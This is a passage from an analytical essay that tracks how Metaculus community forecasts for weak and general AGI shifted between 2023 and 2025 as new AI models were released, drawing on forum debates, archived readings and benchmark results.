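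Microsoft researchers then published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* on 22 March. They had tested an early version of GPT-4 on tasks from many fields, and they argued that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete form of AGI. The paper appeared two days before Leong's note and may have influenced some forecasters, although people were already reacting to GPT-4 itself.

The open letter calling for a pause is easier to rule out as an influence on the March readings. In the letter, dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Most people heard of the letter about a week later, after Leong had taken his readings. It could have moved later readings in either direction. Forecasters who expected a pause would presumably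 have chosen later dates, while others may have taken the famous signatories as a sign that AGI was near.

A window around GPT-4's release does not separate these events. Fifteen trading days on either side run from 21 February to 4 April and include LLaMA and its leak, Claude 1, the Microsoft paper and the letter. A window of two or three days would exclude most of them, but it would still include Claude 1, and there are no published medians for the days just before 14 March.

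### Evidence, excitement and new forecasters

Some people thought the mood had changed more than the evidence. In the December discussion, a commenter called Susan II worried that most people on the forum "don't have timelines, just vibes". She said they felt gloomy about AI, saw a new system do something alarming, and took this as confirmation. A similar criticism of Metaculus would be that public excitement drew in new users who forecast early dates, and perhaps led existing forecasters to move their dates earlier too.

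An anonymous commenter on the LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* defended the late revisions. Replying to the argument that people should have expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 years earlier, the commenter wrote that only insiders who had used the earlier models could have done so. To everyone else, news about AGI had sounded much like cryptocurrency hype, and they needed direct access to see that GPT-4 worked and that IBM's Watson, an earlier and heavily advertised system, did not. For most people, the relevant news was therefore a few months old. This is close to Barnett's view of ChatGPT, and it makes excitement harder to separate from evidence, because the public release both caused the excitement and let people check the claims.

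The part of the criticism about new users can be roughly tested. The weak AGI question had 354 forecasters in mid-April 2022 and 747 when The Decoder wrote about it, so the 393 newcomers made up just over half of the total. Nobody seems to have recorded a count for October, December or 24 March.

In February 2021, the weak AGI curve gave a 25% chance that the system would come within about half of the median waiting time. If the December curve had a similar shape, it gave about 25% by mid-2025. If all 393 newcomers arrived after 9 December, every forecast had equal weight and nobody else changed their curve, the newcomers would have needed to give an average of about 73% by mid-2025 to raise the combined forecast to 50%. That would be an extreme view for several hundred people to share. If only half of them arrived after 9 December, the combined forecast would have stayed below 50% even if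 that half had all given 100%.

Recent forecasts carry extra weight, which lowers the required figure. If the newcomers' forecasts counted double, it would fall to about 61% in the first case and about 85% in the second. Some of the 393 must have joined during the busy months of 2022, and others after 24 March, so the truth is probably closer to the second case. New users could have contributed a good deal to the fall but are unlikely to have produced all of it, so existing forecasters probably moved too. The counts can't show whether those existing forecasters were responding to GPT-4's results or to the atmosphere around it.

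The same test is not possible for general AI, because no count for that question is available from these months.

A small team with a stable membership avoids the problem of new arrivals. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record in competitions, published its members' AGI forecasts on 24 January 2023. Six members gave dates between 2034 and 2039 for a 50% chance of AGI, and put the chance of its arrival by 2030 at 26% to 40%. The group defined AGI by a Turing test and told forecasters to follow the intent of the definition rather than its exact wording.

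These dates are close to the Metaculus median of 2038 from about the same time, even though the general AI question also requires a robot. So the Metaculus forecast was not unusually early compared with those of experienced forecasters that winter. This comparison is not evidence for or against the further move to 2033.

### How people received the March medians

Leong found the new medians concerning and asked whether they were the "fire alarm" for AGI. He was referring to Yudkowsky's argument that no single event would make it socially acceptable to act on the danger. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied that they obviously weren't, because most governments did not know Metaculus existed. Greg Colbourn thought the alarm had been ringing since 2017 or 2020 and was now "deafening".

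Others asked what the numbers referred to. Jonathan Yan wondered why people were still forecasting weak AGI if Microsoft's researchers had already found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied that the question is about four specific criteria, which he quoted. David Mathers added that neither Metaculus definition requires a system that could automate all labour or scientific research. Both rely on technical benchmarks that people presume go along with such abilities. GPT-4 made this difference more important, because a model could now come close to several of the benchmarks while being far from able to replace most workers.

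Christopher King noticed that the forecasts were inconsistent. On a third Metaculus question, forecasters expected it to take 42.6 months to get from weak AGI to superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Adding this to the weak AGI median puts superintelligence at around the start of 2029, about four years before the general AI median. A superintelligent system should be able to do what the general AI question requires, so it makes little sense for superintelligence to come first. Another commenter attributed this to different criteria, but King replied that the criteria still implied a longer gap.

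The mismatch is probably due partly to different groups of people answering the questions. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the superintelligence question had only 344 participants even in June 2026, while the general AI question had more than 1,900. The site doesn't require the groups' forecasts to agree. This is also a reason not to treat the gap between the weak and general medians as a considered estimate of how long weak AI would take to lead to general AI.

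Guy Raveh, one of the harshest critics, said that the medians were no more reliable than chance and that nobody should defer to them. Vasco Grilo then looked up the site's Brier score on yes-or-no questions about AI. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecasts on AI questions | Number of questions | Community forecast | Metaculus' own weighted forecast |
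|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month before resolution | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months before | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year before | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

A year before questions resolved, the community forecast was no better than chance. Metaculus' separate forecast, which combined predictions with different weights, did far better on the same questions. This suggests that the forecasters collectively had useful information, but that the community forecast did not combine it well. The widely quoted AGI medians were community forecasts.

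A month later, *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* reported a fuller analysis by Grilo with somewhat better results. Metaculus scored 0.160 on AI questions, better than the 0.248 that a simple guess from past results would have scored. Forecasting gets easier as the answer approaches, so part of the difference may come from how far ahead people were predicting. Metaculus also beat the simple guess by less on AI questions than on the average topic. None of these figures covers date questions with answers many years away, and even the short-range result is weak evidence because it includes just 13 questions at one year.

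Some people had less dismissive reasons for keeping their dates unchanged after GPT-4. One commenter in *How did you update on AI safety in 2023* kept the same timeline because the only thing about the model that surprised them was its ability to handle images. They were also surprised by how quickly governments began to take AI seriously.

On 26 March, the forecaster titotal predicted no AGI within ten years. He expected a bubble like the dot-com boom, which would end when people discovered how badly deep learning did in fields without enormous datasets or where mistakes have serious consequences. He thought AGI was decades away, if it came at all. His ten-year prediction was closer to the Metaculus forecast than it sounds, because with a median of about 2033, Metaculus forecasters gave a roughly even chance that no general AI system would exist by then.

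## Gemini, Claude 3 and GPT-4o: the forecasts from July 2023 to August 2024

After the middle of 2023, the medians stopped moving to earlier dates, although AI companies released several strong models over the next year. By the end of 2024, both medians were later than those The Decoder had reported in the spring or early summer of 2023.

| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | Years remaining | General AI median | Years remaining |
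|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March to 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5–2.8 | October 2031 | 8.2–8.6 |
| December 2023 | March 2026 | 2.3 | | |
| 3 January 2024 | | | about 2032 | about 8 |
| February 2024 | | | 2031 | 7–8 |
| May 2024 | | | 2032 | 7.6–8.6 |
| End of 2024 | October 2026 or March 2027 | 1.8 or 2.2 | August 2033 | 8.6 |

The last row falls outside the period because there seem to be no published readings from the summer of 2024. Its two weak AGI figures come from different sources. Andrews and Farboodi give the forecast at the end of 2024 as March 2027. A saved copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) gives 14 October 2026. That copy dates from 30 December at the latest and may be weeks or months older.

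### Dates that slipped while the wait stayed the same

Between mid-2023 and December of that year, the forecast date for weak AGI moved about two months later, but the time remaining until that date shrank by three to six months. The date moved faster during 2024, by seven to twelve months, so the remaining time fell by half a year at most and may hardly have changed.

The median date for general AI was about eight years away in almost every reading. Between The Decoder's article and the end of 2024, a period of 17 to 21 months, the date moved 22 months later, or about a month for each month that passed. The changes in between are harder to measure because two of the readings give only a year. ARK Invest's chart shows about eight years remaining on 3 January 2024, which could mean any date from mid-2031 to mid-2032. *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, a page by the research group AI Impacts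 last updated on 29 January, lists forecasts from 2031 to 2038 for Metaculus and two small Manifold markets, so the Metaculus date was no earlier than 2031. Neither the date nor the remaining time clearly changed from January to February. By May the date was later, and the remaining time was probably a little longer too.

Someone comparing the forecast with that of a year before would have missed the standstill. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI scenarios, reviewed predictions in 2024 and reported that Metaculus users expected AGI in 2031, ten years earlier than in February 2023. It counted this as part of a general trend towards earlier dates. But the median had already reached about 2033 by 24 March 2023 and October 2031 by mid-July at the latest, so the whole ten-year move was at least seven months old. (Another passage in the review gives the Metaculus date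 as 2030, so the figure may be a year out.)

If the 2041 reading is right, the general AI median dropped by about eight years between February and late March 2023, and more of the drop would have come close to GPT-4's release than the winter reading of 2038 suggests.

ARK's chart has a related problem. It extends the curve in two ways, one assuming that the forecast was by then well tuned and the other that forecasters would keep making the same error. On the second assumption, the predicted time remaining until AGI should have kept falling quickly, but it was no shorter a year later.

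### The releases of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023. It could read about 75,000 words at once, and people in the United States and Britain could use it through a public website. The Decoder's readings may date from before or after the release, so they can't show whether the release moved the medians.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced on 15 February 2024, could process about an hour of video in a single prompt. Claude 3 followed on 4 March, and its largest version was the first rival that many users preferred to GPT-4. In February, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was a date in 2031. In May, it was a date in 2032. If either model brought the forecast forward, the effect had disappeared by May.

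OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. It handled text, sound and images in one network and could hold a spoken conversation with little delay. These abilities were relevant to the general AI question, whose Turing test lets judges send audio and images. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives a median of 2032 for that question in the same month, but that figure could easily predate the launch.

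Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June, outperformed the largest Claude 3 model at a fifth of the price, and improved especially in programming. The next general AI reading, taken six months later, was August 2033. OpenAI had also released its first reasoning model by then, so the reading is of little use for judging Claude 3.5 Sonnet's effect on the forecast.

These readings are too far apart to rule out brief responses to releases, and there probably were some. Across the releases of 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi found that the weak AGI median typically moved earlier in the weeks around a release, while the general AI median showed no clear change. Only two of their release dates fall before July 2023, so GPT-4 alone can't explain the result. Yet the weak AGI median was later at the end of 2024 than in mid-2023, so it must have moved later between releases by more than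 it moved earlier around them.

New forecasters don't explain the standstill very well either. Andrews and Farboodi report that the weak AGI question had over 600 forecasters at the start of 2023 and over 1,500 at the end of 2024. It had 747 when The Decoder wrote about it, so the number then doubled while the median moved by about a year. Either the newcomers broadly agreed with the existing forecasters, or the two groups' changes cancelled out. Newcomers are also a less likely cause of the fall in early 2023, since fewer than 150 joined between the start of that year and The Decoder's article.

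### The argument over Gemini 1.0

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, nine months after GPT-4. It had trained the model on text, images, audio and video together. Gemini came in three sizes, and Google's headline results put the largest, Ultra, ahead of GPT-4 on most tests. That day, however, Google released only the medium-sized Pro to the public, through the Bard chatbot. Google also published a video in which Gemini seemed to follow a person's drawings and hand movements live. Within two days it was clear that the video was misleading, because Google had produced the responses from still images and written prompts.

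In *Google DeepMind releases Gemini*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that people should now consider AGI in the near future less likely, because Google had released a model worse than GPT-4 and promised a better one for the next year. The commenter reasoned that people would have expected AGI sooner if Google had demonstrated a massive leap, so they should expect it later after a disappointment. The commenter was also tired of hype, since rumours had spread that autumn that OpenAI had secretly built AGI.

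Another commenter, Ryan, thought the change should be small. He argued that a mild disappointment had always been likely and a huge leap unlikely, so a disappointment should move the forecast less than a leap would. He thought that even if Google never released a better language model, this would matter less than if it released one that transformed the economy.

A made-up example shows how both can be right. Suppose a forecaster gives weak AGI a 50% chance of arriving by March 2026, and sees a 10% chance that Gemini will be a great leap, which would raise the forecast to 77%. If Gemini isn't a great leap, the forecast should fall to 47%, because 0.1 × 77 + 0.9 × 47 = 50. The forecast moves in the direction the critic wanted, but only by three percentage points.

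The critic accepted the point about asymmetry but said it didn't apply to everyone. At the time, the Metaculus forecast put about a 20% chance on weak AGI arriving in 2024 and 16% on 2025. People who expected AGI within a year had presumably counted on a model like Gemini, and the critic thought they should revise their forecasts a lot.

Ryan also cited a Manifold market on whether Gemini would be better than GPT-4, where the probability had dropped from 80% to about 60%. He did not consider this much of an update. The critic called it a decent one but objected that the market seemed to depend on a test of arithmetic word problems, which had little to do with which model was better.

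The Metaculus figures fit Ryan's view slightly better. The median in the discussion was March 2026, two months later than in mid-2023. But there is no reading from just before 6 December, so the change could have come at any time since the summer. The median could also have moved to an earlier date when Google announced Gemini, then back to a later one after people learned about the video.

### Was the weak AGI question measuring the right things?

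The critic's second complaint was about the Metaculus question itself. The forecast still gave a 13% chance that weak AGI had arrived before December 2023. Some of this was defensible, because a panel could later rule that an existing system had qualified, but some probably came from forecasters who had never returned to update their curves. Spreading the whole 13% proportionally over later dates would have moved the median roughly five months later.

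The critic put the real chance for 2024 and 2025 at close to zero because of two of the four criteria. One was the Turing test, which the critic thought language models were very bad at, especially after training on human feedback. The critic cited an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, sometimes did better. ELIZA did beat GPT-3.5 in that experiment, but the best version of GPT-4 beat ELIZA. The other criterion was the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Outsiders could not check this because developers collected almost everything they could find and did not publish the data. The critic concluded that many people forecast from a general feeling about AI and ignored the question's terms.

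Ryan thought the forecast was broadly reasonable but the question was poor, because its tasks were not very important or interesting. He believed that GPT-4 with image input, which OpenAI had opened to the public that autumn, probably already met the pronoun and SAT criteria and might manage *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result of the Turing test would depend on how hard the judges tried and on whether anyone trained a strong model for it. The question might therefore resolve without any better model, or stay open because nobody ran a serious test.

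Ryan had not known about the SAT rule until the critic quoted it. He said it changed his view of whether the question would resolve soon and lowered his opinion of the criteria. He had suggested using an exam written after the model's training ended, but the critic said they would be very upset to lose points because somebody had relaxed the rule.

The critic was right that people should answer a question on its stated terms, and Ryan's surprise suggests that even well-informed people had not read those terms closely. But that doesn't mean the chance was near zero. Some forecasters may have expected the panel that rules on disputes to be lenient, and others did pay attention to the wording, as David Johnston had after Gato. As the critic expected, the question did not resolve in 2024 or 2025, but a forecast of 36% also implied that it probably would not.

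The flat median is consistent with both sides of this dispute, but each side implies a different explanation for it. If forecasters were following the criteria, they had little reason to respond to Gemini or Claude 3, because neither release brought a serious Turing test or a clean set of training data any closer. If they were following their general impression of AI, the flat median suggests that the new models didn't impress them much.

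### Talk of a slowdown

People were waiting for GPT-5 throughout this period, but OpenAI did not announce until late May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next major model. Some prominent people doubted that the successor would be much better than GPT-4. Bill Gates told a German newspaper in October 2023 that there were reasons to think the technology had reached a plateau. In spring 2024 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argued that the best systems from several companies had all reached roughly GPT-4's level, and he took this as a sign of diminishing returns.

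The wait itself was weak evidence of a slowdown, because only 17 months had passed since GPT-4 by the end of August 2024, and OpenAI had taken almost 34 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The similarity of the leading models was better evidence, although it could also mean that rivals had spent the year catching up and that nobody had yet tried a much larger model.

Metaculus forecasters don't appear to have left much record of whether the talk influenced them. The critic in the Gemini discussion did give disappointment as a reason for later dates, but the disappointment was with one product, not the whole field. Ryan expected GPT-5 to arrive within one to two years and to be as informative as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been, even for people who followed AI closely. Anyone who agreed with him had a good reason not to change their forecast when Claude 3 or GPT-4o came out. Forecasters who were counting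 on GPT-5 to meet the weak AGI criteria would have had to choose a later date each time they pushed back their expected release date for GPT-5. This would produce a slow slip like the one in the readings, but this account of their reasons is a guess.

Later progress is evidence against a lasting plateau. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026, and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and he himself had all expected slower progress. His comparison starts well after August 2024, so it doesn't test what people believed while they waited for GPT-5, but it does suggest that they were watching for too narrow a kind of progress. Of the four sources of improvement Todd had named in March 2025, only one was the initial training on ever more text that had produced GPT-3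 and GPT-4. The others were reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power while they answer, and software that lets them act as agents.

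## The reasoning models o1 and o3, September 2024 to July 2025

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, while people were still waiting for GPT-5. The company had changed how it trained the model and how much computation the model used for each answer.

### How the reasoning models worked

Users could already get a language model to reason in steps through chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI now used reinforcement learning to train a model to do this well without being asked. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

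Usually, the model is given a mathematics or programming problem whose answer a computer can check. It makes many attempts, each a long chain of reasoning followed by an answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the chains that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, the model learns useful behaviors, such as checking its work or trying a second approach when the first fails. OpenAI published few details of its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a method of this kind in January 2025.

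o1 also used more computation per answer. GPT-4o began its reply almost at once, while o1 could reason for a minute or more. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of the computation used, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI reported 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for o1 with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. The preview version released to the public in September was weaker.

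For forecasters, this meant that developers could make progress without a much larger model, by training further on problems with checkable answers or using more computation for each answer. It was less clear how much the method would help with tasks that a computer cannot grade, such as the conversation in a Turing test.

### The dates of o1 and o3

The full o1 followed on 5 December. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, released a smaller version, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, and released o3 itself on 16 April. Researchers therefore have a choice of dates. Andrews and Farboodi use the dates for o1-preview and o3-mini in the latest version of their paper, but used the date for the full o1 in an earlier one.

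The choice of date also affects how fast progress in 2025 looks. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses public release dates, so it counts o3 as 2025 progress. Dating o3 by its announcement would move that progress to 2024 and make 2025 look slower.

Most of the news about o3 came with its announcement, which included surprising results on two tests. The first, ARC-AGI, is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. GPT-4o had scored 5%, while o3 scored 76% within the test's spending limit and 88% with 172 times as much computation. The second, FrontierMath, is a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. The easiest quarter were about as hard as olympiad problems, and the hardest quarter would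 typically need a specialist in that branch of mathematics. Earlier models had solved under 2%, and OpenAI reported 25% for o3.

These results were striking for December 2024, but there were reasons for caution. In January it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. The model OpenAI released in April was cheaper to run than the one it had announced, and it scored lower. Epoch AI measured about 10% on FrontierMath, and the ARC-AGI organisers measured 53% at the medium setting. A forecaster who had revised in December because of the headline scores had some reason to partly reverse that revision in April.

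### The readings, and a conflict at the end of 2024

The best general AI readings come from two saved copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, dated 22 December 2024, two days after the o3 announcement, and 22 February 2025. Andrews and Farboodi and a citation check on Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines* each give one more figure for the turn of the year. The weak AGI readings come from Andrews and Farboodi and from three saved copies of the question, two of which have two possible dates each.

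| Question | Date of reading | Median | Middle 50% range | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 22 December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 7.0 |
| General AI | End of 2024 (Andrews and Farboodi) | August 2033 | | 8.6 |
| General AI | Start of 2025 (Longterm Wiki) | July 2031 | | 6.5 |
| General AI | 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5.1 |
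| Weak AGI | End of 2024 (Andrews and Farboodi) | March 2027 | | 2.2 |
| Weak AGI | 21 December 2024 or 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | 2.0 or 1.9 |
| Weak AGI | 30 December 2024 or 2 March 2025 | 14 October 2026 | September 2025 to May 2029 | 1.8 or 1.6 |
| Weak AGI | 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1.8 |

The general AI figures for the end of 2024 can't all be right. August 2033 is 19 months later than the median Metaculus showed on 22 December. If both figures were correct, the forecast date would have moved 19 months later in the next nine days, while people were still reacting to o3, and then more than three years earlier by 22 February.

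Longterm Wiki's figure is second-hand, and the site's automated check found that the cited source only partly supported the claim. But the figure fits the two saved copies well. Between those copies, the median moved 21 months earlier. If it moved at a steady pace, it passed mid-July 2031 in about the second week of January.

Andrews and Farboodi could have arrived at a later date in at least two ways. They may have used a version of the pooled forecast that weights old and new forecasts equally, whereas the site's usual median favours recent ones. Many old forecasts on this question were made when the median was much later, so equal weighting would probably make the date later. Or their figure may come from a little before the end of the year, since their last full measurement window, around the release of the full o1, ended on about 20 December. In that case the median would have moved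 19 months earlier within two days of the o3 announcement, which is very fast for a question with more than 1,400 forecasters.

Neither explanation is confirmed. The saved copy is the better evidence because it shows the site's own median and has a definite date. Measured from the median in that copy, the forecast moved 21 months earlier in the two months after the announcement. Using August 2033 as the starting median makes the shift 40 months, which nearly doubles the apparent effect of o3.

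The choice also affects how far the forecast moved in the quiet period before the reasoning models. If the median at the end of 2024 was January 2032 and not August 2033, it was only three months later than in The Decoder's reading, and the time left until the median date had fallen by more than a year.

The weak AGI figures may not conflict. If the two saved copies date from late January and early March, the median moved from March 2027 to December 2026 and then to October 2026. If they date from December, their medians are three to five months earlier than the one Andrews and Farboodi give.

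The number of forecasters gives some support to the later dates. The question gained 27 forecasters between the two copies, which is three a day if both copies are from December and slightly less than one a day otherwise. The general AI question gained exactly one a day between 22 December and 22 February. This is weak evidence, since o3 could have attracted many forecasters in the last days of December, but it suggests that the median of October 2026 may have been recorded in March 2025 rather than at the end of 2024.

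### Did o1 move the medians?

In May 2024 the general AI median was some date in 2032, and on 22 December it was 1 January 2032. In between, OpenAI released o1-preview and the full o1 and announced o3, yet the median moved earlier by at most a year, if at all. In December 2023 the weak AGI median was March 2026. It was October 2026 or later in every reading from the following winter, so o1 didn't reverse the drift toward later dates on that question either.

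This doesn't rule out a response in the autumn. There seem to be no published readings between the summer and 20 December, so the median could have moved later over the summer and then back. If the August 2033 figure turned out to describe an earlier week of that autumn, something like this must have happened.

There are reasons to expect a small response, though. Journalists had been writing for months about the project, code-named Strawberry, so its existence surprised few people who followed AI. The first version was slow and not much better than GPT-4o at ordinary writing. It also did little to meet the weak AGI criteria that GPT-4 had not met, since stronger mathematics could not help with *Montezuma's Revenge* or with the limit on exams in the training data.

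The general AI question was a somewhat better match. It requires an average of 90% on the dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, and OpenAI reported 92% for o1. But GPT-4o had scored 88%, so anyone following the scores would have expected some model to pass 90% soon. The programming requirement also came closer to being met. The robot and two-hour Turing test requirements remained unmet, and a forecaster who thought those would take longest had little reason to revise their forecast.

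### The fall after o3

In the two months after the o3 announcement, the general AI median moved from 1 January 2032 to 4 April 2030, its largest documented change since early 2023. The remaining time fell by 27%.

The rest of the curve also moved earlier. The date with a 25% chance came nine and a half months earlier, and the date with a 75% chance came five years earlier, moving from April 2043 to April 2038. The probability on dates after 2199 fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The late end moved most in years, but the early end moved most as a proportion of the time remaining, by 37% compared with 28% for the late end. This looks like a broad change of view, because a few enthusiasts adding very early dates would have raised the chance of AGI in the next two or three years without moving the late end much.

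Most of the fall must have come from existing forecasters, because too few new ones joined to explain much of it. The question had 1,437 forecasters in December and 1,499 in February, so newcomers made up about 4% of the total. Linear interpolation between the published points of the December curve gives about a 40% chance of AGI by April 2030. Even if all 62 newcomers had been certain of AGI by then, each would have needed more than four times the weight of an existing forecaster to raise the combined figure to 50%.

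However, the median gave more weight to recent forecasts, so anyone who returned in January to enter an earlier date counted for more than someone who had left an old forecast in place. If the people who returned were mainly those impressed by o3, the median would overstate how far the whole group had moved.

The most likely reason o3 would have had a larger effect than o1, which introduced the method, is how quickly it followed. When o1-preview came out, a forecaster could reasonably think that OpenAI had found a single improvement whose gains would soon run out. Three months later the company had another model with much higher scores, apparently from more of the same training. That was evidence of how quickly such models might improve in 2025, which matters more to a date forecast than one good score.

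Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions for the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model must fix real faults in software. The starting record was 72%, the score OpenAI had announced for o3. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 81%, so forecasters expected a gain of 16 points, and the actual gain was nine. Some had argued that reasoning models would be especially good at this kind of task, and others that companies would train specifically for the test. Forecasters made a larger error on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they underestimated progress.

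### Other news in January and February

Much else happened between the two saved copies. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January. R1 came close to o1 on many tests, and DeepSeek published the model's weights and training method. A week later, shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, fell 17% in a day.

R1 showed that the method behind reasoning models was simple enough for another company to reproduce within months, which made it less likely that OpenAI's results depended on some secret. That was a reason to forecast earlier AGI dates, since more companies could now work on the same approach. R1 was also cheap for its ability, although the fall in cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Many people were surprised that a Chinese company was so close to the leading American ones, but this matters more for the question of who reaches AGI first than for when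 it arrives.

The day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January, a day before o3-mini, and Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out two days after the February reading, so it can't have influenced that reading.

The 21-month fall includes the response to all of this news, but leaves out any response in the two days before the first saved copy. The full effect of o3 was larger than the copies show if many forecasters revised as soon as they saw its scores, and smaller if R1 or Stargate changed their minds. The order of events favours o3 as the main cause, because the July 2031 figure would mean that the median had already fallen by about six months when R1 appeared, but that figure is the weakest of the four.

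The weak AGI median moved much less over the winter, at most from March 2027 to October 2026. But that date was already close, so the proportional change was similar. If the October 2026 forecast was recorded in early March, the remaining time fell by about a quarter, from 2.2 years to 1.6, nearly the same proportion as for general AI.

### From March to July 2025

On 19 March METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a study of how long a task AI agents could complete. Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then used those times to find the task length at which each model succeeded in half its attempts. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then available. If the trend continued, by around the end of the decade agents would handle tasks that take a person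 a month.

The study quickly became a standard argument for early AGI dates, but it was less decisive for people who had already expected fast progress. In August, the Redwood Research post accepted that extending METR's results with a fast doubling time could give early dates. It gave more weight to the absence in 2025 of the unusually fast progress its author had thought quite possible. It also questioned whether METR's tasks could measure much beyond eight hours. The trend also concerned software work, and neither Metaculus question depends mainly on that.

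Reasoning models did poorly on other tests from the same month. Within hours of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, researchers gave its problems to several of them, including R1 and o3-mini, and no model's proofs earned more than 5% of the marks. On a second version of ARC-AGI, released that month, people averaged 60% and every model scored below 5%. A forecaster in late March could therefore conclude either that reasoning models had started a new trend of rapid progress or that they did well only when a computer could mark the final answer.

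The full o3 came out on 16 April, and new models in the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok series came out between late February and early July. On 18 July, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was 2 May 2027, six and a half months later than the winter's lowest reading. The early end of the middle range had moved about four months later, and the late end about a year later. The median date was about 1.8 years away, as far as in the winter or slightly farther.

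Neither o3 nor any other model released in spring 2025 had a lasting effect on the weak AGI median. Brief moves around individual releases can't be ruled out, because there are no readings between early March and 18 July. There seems to be no published reading of the general AI median from those months, so we don't know how it responded to the METR study or the full o3.

The mathematics results soon looked out of date. On 19 July, a day after that reading, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model two days later.

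### Short timelines in public and on Metaculus

Public discussion changed much more than the medians did. In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote, "Systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view." Around the same time, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he expected AI to surpass humans at every task within two to three years. On 3 April a team led by Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how this might happen. It reached a very wide audience.

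In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. The systems pass human level in the middle of that year and become superintelligent by early 2028. The team's own estimates varied, though many readers took 2027 to be its best estimate. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained that Kokotajlo's median for this "intelligence explosion" had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the summer of 2024. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

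Kokotajlo, perhaps the best-known forecaster of early AGI, moved his median one year further out in the months when OpenAI released o1 and announced o3. The time remaining until his median date stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the time remaining on the general AI question shrank.

The Metaculus forecast of 4 April 2030 was already within the range of the *AI 2027* team's medians six weeks before the scenario came out, although the team was forecasting a different event. The scenario offered reasons for its dates but no new system to test, so it gave forecasters who already knew the arguments little reason to change their forecasts. In any case, the weak AGI median was later in July than it had been in the winter.

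Amodei's forecast of two to three years was bolder. Linear interpolation between the published points of Metaculus's February curve gives about a 35% chance of general AI by early 2028. The Metaculus question also sets a much lower bar than Amodei's, which was surpassing people at everything.

The general AI question is also stricter than some other definitions of AGI, because it requires a robot. *Forecasting AGI*, an Alignment Forum post that compares Metaculus with Manifold, suggests that different criteria could explain why the two sites disagreed. The Manifold markets it discusses define AGI as a system that can in theory perform any intellectual task a person can, with no mention of a robot. The post argues that this is closer to what people mean by AGI, and that an AI system could transform the world without being able to handle objects. Someone who agreed could expect AGI in 2027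 and still forecast 2030 on the general AI question because of the robot requirement.

In proportion to the time remaining, the general AI median fell only a little less that winter than it had between the winter of 2022–23 and late March 2023, when it fell by about a third. The later fall attracted more attention, partly because a date in 2030 sounds much nearer than one in 2033. But Metaculus users had made most of their shift to early dates before the end of 2023, and much of the talk in early 2025 came from people who were only then reaching similar dates. After February the median moved later, but by late 2026 it was back at almost the same date, 15 April 2030.

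## From GPT-5 to the models of late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. It answered easy requests quickly and passed harder ones to a reasoning model. Many forecasters had been waiting for it since 2023. The median forecast date for weak AGI hardly changed in the weeks around the release, but by late October it had moved six months further into the future. During 2026 both medians moved earlier again, and most of the documented change had happened by the end of July.

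| Date | Release or result | Weak AGI median (years remaining) | General AI median (years remaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | | | 4 April 2030 (5.1) |
| 18 July 2025 | | 2 May 2027 (1.8) | |
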